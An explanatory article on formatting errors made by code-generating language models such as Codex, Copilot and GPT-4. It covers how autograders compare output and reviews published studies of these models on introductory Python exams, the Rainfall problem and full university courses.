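# Output-Formatting Failures in Code-Generating Language Models

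## How generated code is checked, and what its format covers

A code-generating language model takes a request in ordinary language, or a partly written piece of code, and produces source code. Other software often does the first check, running the new code on test inputs and comparing its output with the expected output.

A formatting failure is a result with the right content in a form that breaks a requirement. For example, a program may add up the right prices and print the right sum, but leave off the full stop that the expected line ends with. Researchers who set OpenAI's model Codex a first-year programming exam in 2021 met slips of this kind. Their later article, *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, calls them trivial formatting errors and gives a missing comma or full stop as the example. A person would hardly notice such an error, but a program that expects an exact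 line may stop or carry on with a wrong value. A model that drops full stops may have trouble only with exact strings, or it may tend to drop requirements of every sort.

### How a model writes a program

Language models read and write text in small units called tokens. In code, a token may be a keyword, part of a variable name, a bracket or a run of spaces. Spacing takes up much of a typical source file, so Codex, the model introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), has special tokens for runs of whitespace of different lengths. With these, it needs about 30% fewer tokens to represent the same code.

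Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Generation ends when a stop marker appears or the text reaches a length limit. Chen and colleagues stopped Codex at signs such as the start of a new function or class, because it would otherwise have kept writing.

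The drawing step is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model has just written the word "euros" inside a print statement and can continue in only two ways. At temperature 1, it adds a full stop with probability 0.8 and omits it with probability 0.2, odds of 4 to 1. At temperature 0.2, the odds become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so the model omits the full stop about once in a thousand attempts. At temperature 0.8, it omits it in about 15% of attempts. If the two original probabilities were swapped, lowering the temperature to 0.2 would make the model omit the full stop almost every time, because a low temperature makes output more consistent whether or not it is correct.

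Chen and colleagues combined temperature with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability that they set at 0.95.

Two attempts at the same prompt differ because of these draws, and the differences grow. If one attempt opens a loop with `for` and another with `while`, all later tokens in each attempt depend on that word, so the two programs may share little beyond their first line.

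For this reason researchers often count success over several attempts. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes every test. Chen and colleagues generated *n* samples for each problem, counted the *c* samples that passed, and averaged this estimate over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If three samples out of ten are correct, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is about 92%. Higher temperatures suit larger values of *k* because they produce more varied samples, and only one has to be correct. Chen and colleagues found that, for one of their models, a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who takes the first answer and has no tests for choosing among several.

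### Two meanings of "Codex"

OpenAI (2021) described Codex in its August 2021 announcement as a descendant of GPT-3, the company's general text model, with billions of lines of public source code in its training data. Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, and outside developers could send it prompts directly. The model only continued the text it was given, so running its code or giving it test results required additional software. OpenAI deprecated the Codex models in March 2023.

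OpenAI brought back the Codex name in April 2025 for a coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, and used it again in May for one that runs in the cloud. An agent here is a model plus software that lets it open files and run commands. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the model behind the cloud agent learned in training to run tests repeatedly until they passed. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reports that there has been no separate Codex model since GPT-5.4, though the agent software continues.

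Codex is also no longer just a programming tool. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, call it an "agentic coding and work platform", and OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports more than five million weekly users. 9to5Mac reports that it effectively became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July 2026. The 2021 exam results concern the retired Codex model, and the shared name is no reason to expect the same mistakes from the agent.

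### What an autograder compares

An autograder runs a submitted program on a set of test inputs and compares each output with a stored expected output. In programming contests, it is called a judge. CodeRunner, a question type for the online teaching platform Moodle, is a common classroom version. According to the University of Warwick's *STACK and CodeRunner*, students usually paste in their code, see the test results at once, and can correct and resubmit for a small penalty.

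Format enters at the comparison. Take an invented exercise in which a program must add up some prices and print the total in exactly this form:

```
Total: 12.50 euros.
```

For the prices 4.50 and 8.00, two lines of Python are enough:

```python
prices = [4.50, 8.00]
print(f"Total: {sum(prices):.2f} euros.")
```

The format code `.2f` fixes the number of decimals at two, so Python prints 12.50 instead of 12.5. A programmer who writes `print("Total: ", sum(prices), "euros.")` gets the same sum but loses the final zero. The output also has two spaces after the colon, because `print` puts a space between items and `"Total: "` already ends with one.

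A checker might grade a program's output under one of four rules. Exact comparison requires the same characters in the same order. Trimmed comparison deletes spaces at the end of each line and then compares exactly. A looser rule splits both texts at spaces and line breaks and compares them piece by piece, ignoring capitalization and the amount of whitespace. Comparison with numerical tolerance works the same way, but accepts any number within a set distance of the expected one, here 0.001.

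| Printed line | Exact | Trimmed | Case and whitespace ignored | Numerical tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Total: 12.50 euros.` | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The same, with a space at the end | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `total: 12.50 euros.` | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| The correct line, with two spaces after the colon | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
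| `Total: 12.5 euros.` | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `Total:12.50 euros.` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `Total: 12.50 euros` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| `Total: 12.60 euros.` | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The missing full stop, the missing space and the wrong sum in the last row fail under all four rules. The missing space fails because `Total:12.50` is one chunk where the expected line has two. A grader that deleted all whitespace would accept that line, but it would also treat "1 2" and "12" as the same. Similarly, widening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.2 would make the wrong sum pass.

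Judging systems in use tend to be lenient about formatting. The default checker in Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for contest and teaching problems, compares output chunk by chunk. It ignores case and the amount of whitespace unless the problem's author switches on stricter options, and it can also be set to allow numerical tolerance. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2024) for the World Finals of its programming contest for university teams accept a stray blank at the end of a line, and either "Yes" or "yes" unless the problem makes letter case matter. But a program that misspells a required word, such as "impossible", receives the verdict "Wrong Answer", and the notes state that there is no separate verdict for format errors.

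When a judge gives the same verdict for a misspelt word and a failed algorithm, anyone counting formatting failures has to look at the outputs themselves to separate the two. Pass rates also hide the difference. A contest problem normally counts as solved only if every test passes, so a program that leaves a full stop out of a line it always prints fails the whole problem, just as it would with the wrong algorithm.

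A grader's behavior may also differ from its specification. According to a change log on Moodle, CodeRunner's equality grader removed trailing spaces from every line but left tabs and return characters, although its specification called for removing all whitespace. A program whose output met the specification could therefore fail because its lines ended with a tab.

Some tests check a function's return value instead of printed text. In the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for Codex, the model completes a Python function and the tests call it directly. A trailing zero doesn't matter if the function returns a number, because 12.5 and 12.50 are the same value, but every character can matter if it returns a string.

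### Output, source code and reply

So far the format has been that of the program's output, meaning whatever the program prints or returns. `Total: 12.50 euros.` is an example.

Source code can also have a required form. If the exercise forbids Python's built-in `sum`, the two-line program above breaks that rule even though it prints exactly the right line, so comparing outputs won't reveal the problem. The grader has to read the code, and the Kattis specification provides for this with a "static validator", which takes the submitted source files as input. Checking source code for a particular feature differs from comparing it with a reference solution, which researchers used to do to measure correctness. Chen and colleagues objected that many different programs do the same job, so a mismatch with the reference proves little.

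Format also covers the reply, meaning the model's whole message. A user may ask for code and nothing else. If the model begins with "Here is your program:" and a script saves the whole message to a file, Python will stop at the greeting with a syntax error, even if the code below it is correct. Some reply formats are far more intricate. OpenAI's published standing instructions for its 2025 cloud agent specify how the agent must cite files in its final answer, including the type of bracket, the letters before the file path and the way to write a range of line numbers. Constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break a given grammar, can enforce some formats of this kind.

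### What a formatting failure is evidence of

A missing full stop can come from a careless model, an unclear task or an unlucky draw. Telling them apart takes three questions.

An exercise might state that the line must end with a full stop, show the full stop only in a sample output, or include it only in the hidden expected output. Contest rules treat a sample as a statement of the requirement. The ICPC notes, for example, tell teams to follow the sample output's formatting. A classroom exercise may have no such convention. If the prompt neither mentions nor shows the full stop, its absence from a program's output is evidence about the task and hardly any about the model.

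Resampling the model or adding a hint can help show why it missed a formatting requirement. If seven out of ten new samples include the full stop, the model can produce it and the original failure was partly luck. If none do until someone adds "mind the punctuation" to the prompt, the model had the ability but the original prompt did not bring it out. If the model still fails after a plain hint, the problem is more stubborn. Seeing the test results helps more than another attempt or a hint, since they may include the expected line. A student using CodeRunner and an agent that can run the tests both see these results, but a model sampled once does not.

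A requirement for generated code can concern a string or the program's behaviour. "Print `Total:` with a capital T" is a strict string requirement, which an output meets only by matching a given text character for character. "Print a total of zero when the list is empty" concerns behaviour, and a checker could test it while ignoring capitalisation. The distinction is not always sharp, because a missing quotation mark in a file is a string error but may change what another program does when it reads that file.

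Evidence that formatting failures generalise to program behaviour would have to come from requirements that the prompt states plainly. On tasks it can otherwise solve, the same model would omit behavioural requirements about as often as it omits punctuation, and more often on the tasks where it also omits punctuation. Adding requirements to the prompt would make both kinds of omission more common. Evidence against generalisation would be that most of the failures disappear under a lenient comparison rule, or once the prompt spells out the format, while the same programs still meet their behavioural requirements.

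A simple comparison between models cannot show whether errors in punctuation and errors in behaviour have a common cause, because stronger models will probably do better at both either way. Holding the model fixed and varying the requirement is more informative. The results also depend on what the tests cover. An autograder that compares strings detects every missing full stop, but it detects a mishandled empty list only if a test includes one. Without such a test, the model will appear to have trouble only with format.

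## Codex on a first-year programming exam, 2021

In September 2021, several weeks after OpenAI opened Codex to outside developers, five computing education researchers gave the model two Python exams that first-year students had already taken. Finnie-Ansley, Denny and colleagues (2022) published the results in *The Robots Are Coming*. They counted the programs that passed and noted which of the others failed only because of their formatting.

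### The exams and the marking

The exams covered strings, tuples, lists and dictionaries in Python. One of the easier questions asked for the sum of a series of simulated dice rolls. A harder one asked for a sorted list of the keys that share the highest value in a dictionary. *The Robots are Here* (2023), by a working group that gave the same questions to newer models, lists eleven questions for the first exam and twelve for the second.

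The researchers pasted each question into Codex word for word, between triple quotation marks. Python treats text between these marks as a string rather than as instructions, and programmers often use it to describe the code that follows. Codex continued the text with a program, which the researchers ran on the tests used to grade the students. If the program failed, they generated another from the same text at temperature 0.9, up to ten programs in all.

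Every failed attempt took 5% off the marks for the question, so a two-mark question solved on the third attempt earned 1.8 marks. Codex solved 10 of the 23 questions on the first attempt and 19 within ten attempts. After penalties it scored 15.7 out of 20 on the first exam and 19.5 out of 25 on the second, or 78% overall. It ranked 17th when its score was placed alongside those of the 71 students who had taken both exams in 2020.

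The students worked under the same penalties, but a failed attempt helped them more because they could look at the failing program and change one line. Codex started again from the question each time, so if it tended to leave out a full stop, it was as likely to do so on the fourth attempt as on the first.

### Four formatting slips

Four of Codex's programs were correct except for what the researchers called a trivial formatting error. One had to print `The value of 4x is 8.` and left out the full stop. Another reworded the line that asks the user for input. A third printed its request for input inside a loop, so it appeared on every iteration.

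The full stop and the rewording are failures to match a string: the program does its job, and only the characters differ. The repeated request is harder to place, because every character of the line may be correct. This invented program has the same fault:

```python
number = None
while number != 0:
    print("Enter numbers, 0 to stop:")
    number = int(input())
```

Moving the `print` line above the `while` loop fixes the error. An autograder detects extra text in the output, but the underlying mistake is a small behavioural one, since the program prints at the wrong time.

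Finnie-Ansley and colleagues corrected the four formatting errors by hand and counted each correction as another attempt, reasoning that a student using Codex in an exam would make the same correction. Each correction therefore carried a penalty of 5% of the question's marks, and the affected questions were not among the ten that Codex solved on its first attempt. If each error was in a different question, formatting errors added attempts to four of the nine questions that took Codex more than one.

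The marking rule also made the slips look minor. If all 23 questions carried equal marks, just under two each, the four corrections took about 0.4 marks off Codex's total, whereas giving those questions no marks would have lowered it from 35.2 out of 45 to about 28, or from 78% to 62%. That is the worst case, since Codex might have produced the full stop on a fresh attempt.

*The Robots are Here* describes an exam procedure in which the researchers stopped sampling as soon as a program either passed or had only a trivial formatting error. They repaired any such error instead of sampling again, so the study does not show how often Codex would have got the same line right.

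At such a high temperature, the slips could well have been unlucky draws. A model that gives the full stop odds of 4 to 1 at temperature 1 would still omit it in about 18% of attempts at 0.9. The setting was reasonable for a test that allowed ten attempts, but it was poorly suited to finding out what Codex would most often write. A second run at 0.2 would have helped to show whether the slips were bad luck or Codex's most likely output.

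The sample is also small. Four questions out of 23 is 17%, and if the exam were a random draw from all such questions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 37%. But the questions came from a single course, whose teachers had their own habits in wording and in the use of full stops. The exam shows that such slips happened in otherwise correct programs, though it is weak evidence of how common they were.

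### The questions Codex never solved

Codex failed four questions on all ten attempts. Two required pictures made of text, and two restricted which parts of Python a program could use.

One of the picture questions asked for a triangle. The text did not say how many spaces should come before the characters on each line, and a reader had to work that out from the examples. An invented triangle of this general kind looks like this:

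```
  *
 ***
*****
```

If the triangle has *n* rows, row *r* needs *n* − *r* spaces followed by 2*r* − 1 stars. A programmer who sees only the picture has to find both formulas and check that they hold for other sizes. Without the spaces, the stars line up on the left and form a staircase. A checker that ignores the amount of whitespace would accept the staircase, because each line has the same run of stars as the correct triangle. Ignoring whitespace is harmless when the only error is a stray space after a price, but this exercise is mostly about the spaces.

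The triangle is poor evidence that Codex was careless about stated requirements, because the requirement appeared only in the examples. Later experiments examine that situation directly. *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI* describes patterns of characters as a general weakness of Codex, especially when it had to infer the rules from sample inputs and outputs.

The other picture was a histogram. The function had to draw a bar graph in text from the values in a dictionary. Drawings like this can be awkward because a program prints from top to bottom. If the bars stand upright, the program has to determine, for each line, which bars reach that height. A program that gets this wrong has a faulty method, which can't be fixed by adding a punctuation mark.

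#### The word filter

One of the restricted questions gave the program a sentence and a character, and asked it to print every word that starts with that character. Python's `split()` cuts a string into a list of words, but the question ruled it out. According to *The Robots are Here*, the question also stated that the sentence would end with a full stop, and the tests expected the last word without it. A program can meet both conditions by collecting one character at a time (the names are invented):

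```python
def words_starting_with(sentence, letter):
    word = ""
    for ch in sentence:
        if ch == " " or ch == ".":
            if word[:1] == letter:
                print(word)
            word = ""
        else:
            word = word + ch
```

At each space or full stop, the function prints the word it has just collected if its first character matches, then starts a new word.

The published accounts of how Codex failed here disagree. Finnie-Ansley and colleagues reported in 2022 that only one of the ten attempts used `split()` and that the output was wrong. In *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, they and their co-authors write that Codex often used restricted features such as `split()` and often failed the autograder in these cases. This claim was already in the paper's June 2023 preprint, so it was not added during final editing.

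The 2022 figure is a better guide than the later summary because it counts actual programs. Ten attempts is a small sample, but it is enough to cast doubt on "often". A model that broke the ban 40% of the time would produce at most one violation in only about 5% of such samples.

On the original count, Codex followed the ban on `split()` nine times out of ten and still did not solve the problem. The ban may have made the task harder, since it removed the method that most Python programmers would use first. If Codex had used `split()` in most attempts, it would have been ignoring a plainly stated rule about source code, and its missing full stops would have looked like part of a wider habit.

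#### The restricted sort

The remaining question asked for a function that puts four numbers in order using only `min()` and `max()`, which return the smallest and largest of the values they receive. The question forbade lists, loops and `if` statements. The smallest and largest of the four numbers are easy to find, and the work lies in the middle two. Five lines are enough:

```python
a, b = min(a, b), max(a, b)
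c, d = min(c, d), max(c, d)
a, c = min(a, c), max(a, c)
b, d = min(b, d), max(b, d)
b, c = min(b, c), max(b, c)
```

Each line puts two of the numbers in order. After four lines, `a` holds the smallest number and `d` the largest, and the last line orders the middle two. A programmer who hasn't seen this trick may need some time to find it, although Python's ordinary tools can sort four numbers in one short line.

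Codex can fail a question like this by breaking the restriction or by not finding the trick. A result of "unsolved" doesn't show which happened, so it is weak evidence for either. To find out whether the model failed to take a restriction into account, researchers would need a task that stays easy when the restriction applies.

### Empty input in the Rainfall problem

The same study contains early evidence about requirements that don't involve strings, from the Rainfall problem, which teachers and researchers have given to beginners since the early 1980s. *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?* (Seppälä, Ihantola, Isohanni and colleagues, 2015) quotes one version, in which a program reads daily rainfall figures until it meets the number 99999 and then outputs the average of the figures before it.

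The exercise looks simple, but a full solution must stop at the end marker, ignore negative numbers, sum and count the rest, divide the sum by the count, and handle the case in which there is nothing to count. Seppälä and colleagues point out that some versions treat negative numbers as zeros or as the end marker, some do not mention them, and some are vague about invalid input in general. Older versions require a program that reads input and prints the result, while some recent ones require a function that takes a collection of numbers.

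Finnie-Ansley and colleagues gave Codex seven wordings of the same problem, six from published studies and one from their own teaching. They generated 50 programs from each wording and ran all 350 on ten test cases. The programs varied considerably in structure, generally using `for` loops when the data came as a list and `while` loops when the user typed it in. On average, the programs passed close to half the tests.

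Input with no valid figures was a particular weakness. A short solution shows why:

```python
def rainfall(amounts):
    valid = [a for a in amounts if a >= 0]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
```

For the numbers 4, −1 and 8, the function returns 6.0. For an empty list, it divides zero by zero, and Python stops with an error. Adding `if not valid: return 0` before the last line would prevent this. But the tests might instead require −1, or a message that no average exists, and a programmer can't tell which if the exercise doesn't specify it.

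Codex's programs failed on empty input when the task wording did not mention it, and did better when the wording specified the value to return. This suggests that much of the trouble came from the wording, and is evidence against the idea that Codex ignored requirements even when they were clearly stated. The comparison is loose, though, because the seven wordings also differed in other ways, such as how they treated negative numbers. A cleaner experiment would have compared one wording with and without the sentence about empty input.

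A careful programmer would still have noticed the gap. Even when the exercise doesn't specify a value, returning something sensible is usually better than crashing, and a person could have asked what was intended. The Rainfall failures therefore suggest that Codex was careless in a limited way. It often wrote code for the ordinary case and handled other cases mainly when the text called for it.

Beginners make the same mistake. In a study by Seppälä and colleagues, students at three institutions had to print the average or report that none existed. About half or more solved the problem completely, and most of the bugs came from failing to handle invalid or missing input. Lappalainen, Lakanen and Isomöttönen (2015), in *Revisiting rainfall to explore exam questions and performance on CS1*, found that division by zero was the most common single error in their students' answers. Many of those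 students had written tests for that case but then wrote code that would not pass them, which the researchers attributed partly to the exam being on paper.

These students knew about the requirement and still missed it, so forgetting to handle an empty list and forgetting a full stop may have different causes. An empty list is an unusual input that needs an extra branch in the program, while the full stop is part of a line the program prints every time. Codex made both errors, but the study does not show that it made them in the same programs or under the same conditions.

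The average of about 50% is the share of test cases passed, not the share of programs that were correct. If one of the ten tests used an empty list, a program that crashed on that test but passed the rest would score 90%. Many programs must have had other faults. Some of the wordings were vague, so part of the loss may come from output in an unexpected form.

### Copilot on 166 practice problems

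A larger test followed in July 2022, soon after the general release of GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex. In *Conversing with Copilot*, Denny, Kumar and Giacaman (2023) tried Copilot on all 166 Python problems from CodeCheck, a public website that grades practice exercises. They pasted each description into a code editor, accepted Copilot's suggestion and ran it on the site's tests, about five per problem. A problem counted as solved only if every test passed.

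Copilot solved 79 problems, or 48%, from the original descriptions. For the other 87, the researchers looked at the failing tests and added explanations in English, without editing the code, until Copilot succeeded or they had nothing obvious left to clarify. This solved another 53 problems and left 34 unsolved. Additions that spelled out a method step by step tended to work best.

The member of the team who had not operated Copilot then sorted the 34 unsolved problems by their likely cause:

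| Likely cause | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A concept that Copilot failed on every time | 15 | Swapping the characters on either side of a given one |
| Too long a description after rewording | 11 | A list in which each number *n* appears *n* times |
| No mention of something the solution needs | 4 | Grids with only one row |
| Ambiguous wording | 4 | "Reversing" the diagonals of a grid |

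Formatting does not appear among the causes, but this is limited evidence against formatting failures because the exercises left little room for them. CodeCheck supplied the opening line of a function for 153 of the problems, and the researchers typed `def` to make Copilot write functions for the other 13. A function that returns a number cannot fail because of a missing full stop, for example. Formatting errors were more likely in the 29 string problems, 20 of which Copilot eventually solved.

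The classification also leaves out the 53 problems that Copilot solved after rewording. Some of those first attempts might have failed because of a detail of form, but Denny and colleagues did not count the causes of those failures. Even for the 34 problems it covers, they present the categories only as possible explanations.

Several of their examples bear on the questions that the 2021 exam left open. One exercise asked for all the positions of a value in a list, without using the `find` or `index` methods. Copilot suggested a loop that used neither. One program is weak evidence, but it agrees with the original count for `split()` and not with the later claim about restricted features.

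Another exercise asked for the average length of all strings in a list that contain a given string. Copilot first produced nonsensical arithmetic. After the researchers described the steps, it correctly added up the lengths and divided by the number of matches. If no string matches, this program divides by zero, as the Rainfall programs did. It still passed, because CodeCheck neither specifies a result for that case nor tests it. The Rainfall tests included the case, so the same omission lowered Codex's score in that study.

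In a third example, Copilot came closer to dropping a stated requirement. The exercise was to shift each row of a grid one place to the right, put a zero in the leftmost column and discard the rightmost one. For the row 1, 2, 3, the correct answer is 0, 1, 2. Copilot tended to move the last number to the front, giving 3, 1, 2, although the description mentioned both the zero and the discarded column. When the researchers wrote the removal and the insertion as two numbered steps, Copilot got it right.

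Here the model failed to meet a clear requirement about behaviour, though it was able to meet it and the exercise did not involve punctuation. Rotating a row is a common operation, and Copilot may have produced the familiar version instead of the one requested. A missing full stop could arise in a similar way if most printed lines in the training code end without one, but neither study tested that explanation. Denny and colleagues also saw Copilot suggest different code for the same descriptions when they returned to some of the problems several weeks later.

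## GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Copilot on the same exam and in full courses, 2023

In July 2023, almost two years after the Codex exam, an international working group gave the same 23 questions to three newer systems. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model, the free version of ChatGPT used GPT-3.5-turbo, and GitHub Copilot was free for students and teachers. *The Robots are Here* lists the attempt on which each system solved each question. An asterisk marks every solution that needed a trivial formatting fix, such as adding a full stop or deleting an extra line of output.

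### The exam results

The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 under the same conditions as Codex, with up to ten attempts per question. For Copilot, they pasted the question into an empty file and accepted the first suggestion. A formatting fix again counted as one extra attempt.

| | Codex (2021) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions solved, out of 23 | 19 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
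| Solved by the first program, with no fix | 10 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Solved with a formatting fix | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rainfall wordings solved, out of 7 | – | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Solved with a formatting fix | – | 3 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-4 solved three more exam questions than Codex, and its first program passed outright on 16 questions to Codex's ten, but it needed just as many formatting fixes. Those formatting errors hardly show in its marks. According to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, it scored 99.5% on the first exam and 94.4% on the second, and only three of the 71 students did better overall.

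One of GPT-3.5's programs contained the line `print("The sum is", sum)`, but the tests expected a full stop after the number. Adding the full stop as another argument, `print("The sum is", sum, ".")`, leaves a space before it. Programmers usually switch to a different style, such as the f-string `print(f"The sum is {sum}.")`. A model writes from left to right, so it may already have started the line in a style that makes the full stop awkward to add. This could explain some of the missing full stops, though the working group did not test it.

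The researchers stopped at the first program that was correct apart from any formatting errors, so each solved question yielded exactly one such program, however many attempts the model needed. Dividing the number of formatting fixes by the number of solved questions therefore gives a rough estimate of how often a model makes a formatting error when its program is otherwise right. The share was 23% for GPT-3.5, 18% for GPT-4 and 15% for Copilot. For Codex it was 21%, assuming that its four errors were in different questions. The raw counts are a less fair comparison because a model that solves more questions has more chances to make a formatting error.

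If the researchers had kept sampling until a program passed outright, most of the errors would not have appeared in the results. Even a model that omits a full stop in four out of five attempts has about an 89% chance of including it at least once in ten attempts.

These shares come from very few questions. GPT-4's four out of 22 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 39%, so it may make formatting errors half as often as Codex, or more often than Codex. The questions themselves may also have caused some of the errors, since all three systems needed a fix on the fourth question of the first exam and two needed one on the first question.

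Codex never solved four of the questions, and the text histogram was the only one of these that none of the three newer systems solved. Many of Copilot's attempts at the histogram ended before the program was complete, and others drew the same graph whatever the input. All three systems solved the triangle of characters.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also solved the two questions that restricted which parts of Python a program could use. Copilot failed both. In the sorting question, it obeyed the restrictions, but all ten of its programs had faulty logic. In the word filter question, it left the sentence's full stop attached to the last word. The question specified that the sentence would end with a full stop but did not explain what that meant for the program.

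### Negative rainfall and empty lists

For the Rainfall problem, the working group used the exam procedure on all seven wordings instead of generating 50 programs from each. GPT-4 needed a fix on six of them. If its ten fixes had been spread at random over the 29 exam and Rainfall problems it solved, the chance of six or more falling on the Rainfall wordings would have been about 0.3%. *The Robots are Here* attributes these extra errors to vague problem descriptions. GPT-4's worst formatting result is poor evidence of carelessness, because some of the wordings gave few details.

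GPT-3.5 made a more serious omission on a wording that clearly states that "A day with negative rainfall is still counted as a day", with a rainfall of zero. The average for 4, −1 and 8 should therefore be 12 divided by 3, or 4. All ten of GPT-3.5's programs left out the negative day and would have returned 6. Copilot made the same mistake.

This requirement concerned the program's behaviour, and a program can meet it by replacing each figure `a` with `max(a, 0)`. Ten failures out of ten at a temperature of 0.9 are also hard to attribute to chance. If GPT-3.5 had counted the negative days in a quarter of its attempts, it would have failed ten times in a row only about 6% of the time. Other versions of the problem tell the program to ignore negative numbers, so both systems may have produced the more familiar version. Copilot had made a similar substitution a year earlier, when it rotated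 the rows of a grid instead of shifting them.

Copilot also failed two wordings because all of its programs divided by zero when given an empty list. The working group notes that some wordings did not specify what should happen in that case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved both, so a model could sometimes handle an empty list without being told how.

GPT-4's results on Rainfall suggest that the two kinds of error have different causes. Its programs counted the negative days where the text required it and passed the tests with empty lists, but six of the seven needed a formatting fix. If a single tendency to drop requirements caused both kinds of error, a model that rarely made one kind should also have made fewer of the other. The evidence is weak because there were only seven wordings and some were vague about the output.

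### GPT-4's failures on FalconCode

The working group's analysis of FalconCode, a collection of exercises and student programs from the United States Air Force Academy, gives a better idea than the exam of what share of all failures are failures of form. After removing duplicates, the group had 385 exercises. GPT-4 scored 45.4% on average and GPT-3.5 scored 29.3%. These scores were surprisingly low for introductory work, so the group examined every exercise on which GPT-4 had lost marks.

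| Cause of failure | Skill exercises (1–3 lines) | Labs (10–50 lines) | Projects (50–300 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Missing starter code | 58 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing data file | 20 | 46 | 0 |
| No unit tests | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect unit tests | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Unexpected library | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Incorrect structure | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Incorrect solution | 22 | 28 | 0 |
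| Total | 104 | 114 | 9 |

Most of these failures can't be used to judge GPT-4, because the exercises had missing material or bad tests. One exercise required a program to print the items of a list supposedly given to the student, but the collection did not contain the list. The nine projects referred to instructions in PDF files that were also missing. After the researchers removed the 149 exercises with such problems, GPT-4's average rose to 74.1% and GPT-3.5's to 51.4%.

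That left 78 failures. In 25 of them, or 16% of the 155 labs that had complete materials, the program had the wrong structure, typically a function that returned a value where the exercise required a script that read input and printed the result. Such a program could still calculate the right answer. The researchers had instructed the models to use input statements and not to define a function, so in the typical case GPT-4 broke an explicit rule about the source code. Disregarding the failures caused by structure or an unexpected library raised GPT-4's average to 86.8%.

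The other large group consists of 50 incorrect solutions. According to *The Robots are Here*, many had superficial faults, such as failing to round a number to one decimal place, as the exercise's example did. The researchers expected that an explicit instruction would fix such faults, and estimated that GPT-4 was truly wrong in fewer than 5% of cases.

If that estimate is right, GPT-4 failed fewer than 12 of the 236 usable exercises for substantive reasons, and more than 60 of its 78 failures were about form in a broad sense. However, the researchers did not report a count of the superficial faults or a second run with clearer instructions. Instructions can also fail to help, as the ban on function definitions shows.

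### Eight projects with an autograder's feedback

Two studies of a full university-level Python course gave the model feedback on why its program had failed, which the exam and FalconCode tests did not. *Can Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT) Pass Assessments in Higher Education Programming Courses?* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested text-davinci-003, an earlier GPT-3.5 model than the one tested on the exam. *Thrilled by Your Progress!* (Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with GPT-4 later that year.

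The course, *Practical Programming with Python*, has eight projects worth 95 points each. The researchers divided them into 69 coding activities and skipped a few because those required more than writing code. The autograder awards points for meeting rules, such as producing a file with the right fields and data types, and runs many tests for each rule. When a test fails, the student receives a message that usually contrasts the expected and actual results.

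The models received the same messages. After each submission that did not earn full marks, the researchers gave the model its previous solution and the autograder's feedback, then submitted the revised program. They stopped when the program earned full marks or the model returned the same solution again. No human edited the code.

| Work | Points available | GPT-3.5, first submission | GPT-3.5, after feedback | GPT-4, first submission | GPT-4, after feedback |
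|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, loops and complex printing | 35 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 18 |
| Reading and writing files | 15 | 0 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Nested data and a complex report | 55 | 30 | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Object-oriented programming | 95 | 84 | 84 | 93 | 95 |
| Finding and fixing style errors | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Whole course | 760 | 407 | 505 | 545 | 634 |

GPT-4 earned 93 of the 95 points for object-oriented programming on the first submission, although this topic, which covers organising a program around classes of objects, is usually later and harder than loops. On the task with loops and complex printing, it earned 6 out of 35 points. This was one point more than GPT-3.5 earned, although GPT-4 scored 138 points higher on the whole course. The printing and style tasks made up about 8% of the course's points but over a quarter of the points GPT-4 missed on its first submissions.

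In the exam too, GPT-4 solved more questions than Codex but needed as many formatting fixes. In these tests, overall skill rose much faster than formatting accuracy. For the course, Savelka and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0, a control that the exam lacked. Its first programs were therefore close to its most likely answers, so bad luck in sampling cannot explain the low scores.

The printing task tested loops and string handling as well as formatting, and the published scores do not show how many points were lost to each kind of mistake. A rule earns its points only if all its tests pass, so a single missing space could lose as many points as a faulty loop. GPT-4 did not have a general problem with laying out text, since it immediately earned full marks on the work that included a complex report.

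### Which messages led to repairs

Feedback raised GPT-3.5's course score from 53.6% to 66.4% and GPT-4's from 71.7% to 83.4%. In the GPT-3.5 study, Savelka and colleagues found that the model generally made good use of messages that pointed directly to the problem. It had much more trouble with messages that only compared actual and expected output, because it had to work out which part of the program caused the difference.

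In one example, a program had to write data about books to a file but stored the number of pages as text. The autograder reported that the value should be of type `int`, Python's name for a whole number. GPT-3.5 converted it and, without being told, made the same correction to the number of text reviews. The average rating was still text, so the next message gave the required type as `float`, which is for numbers with decimals, and GPT-3.5 corrected that too.

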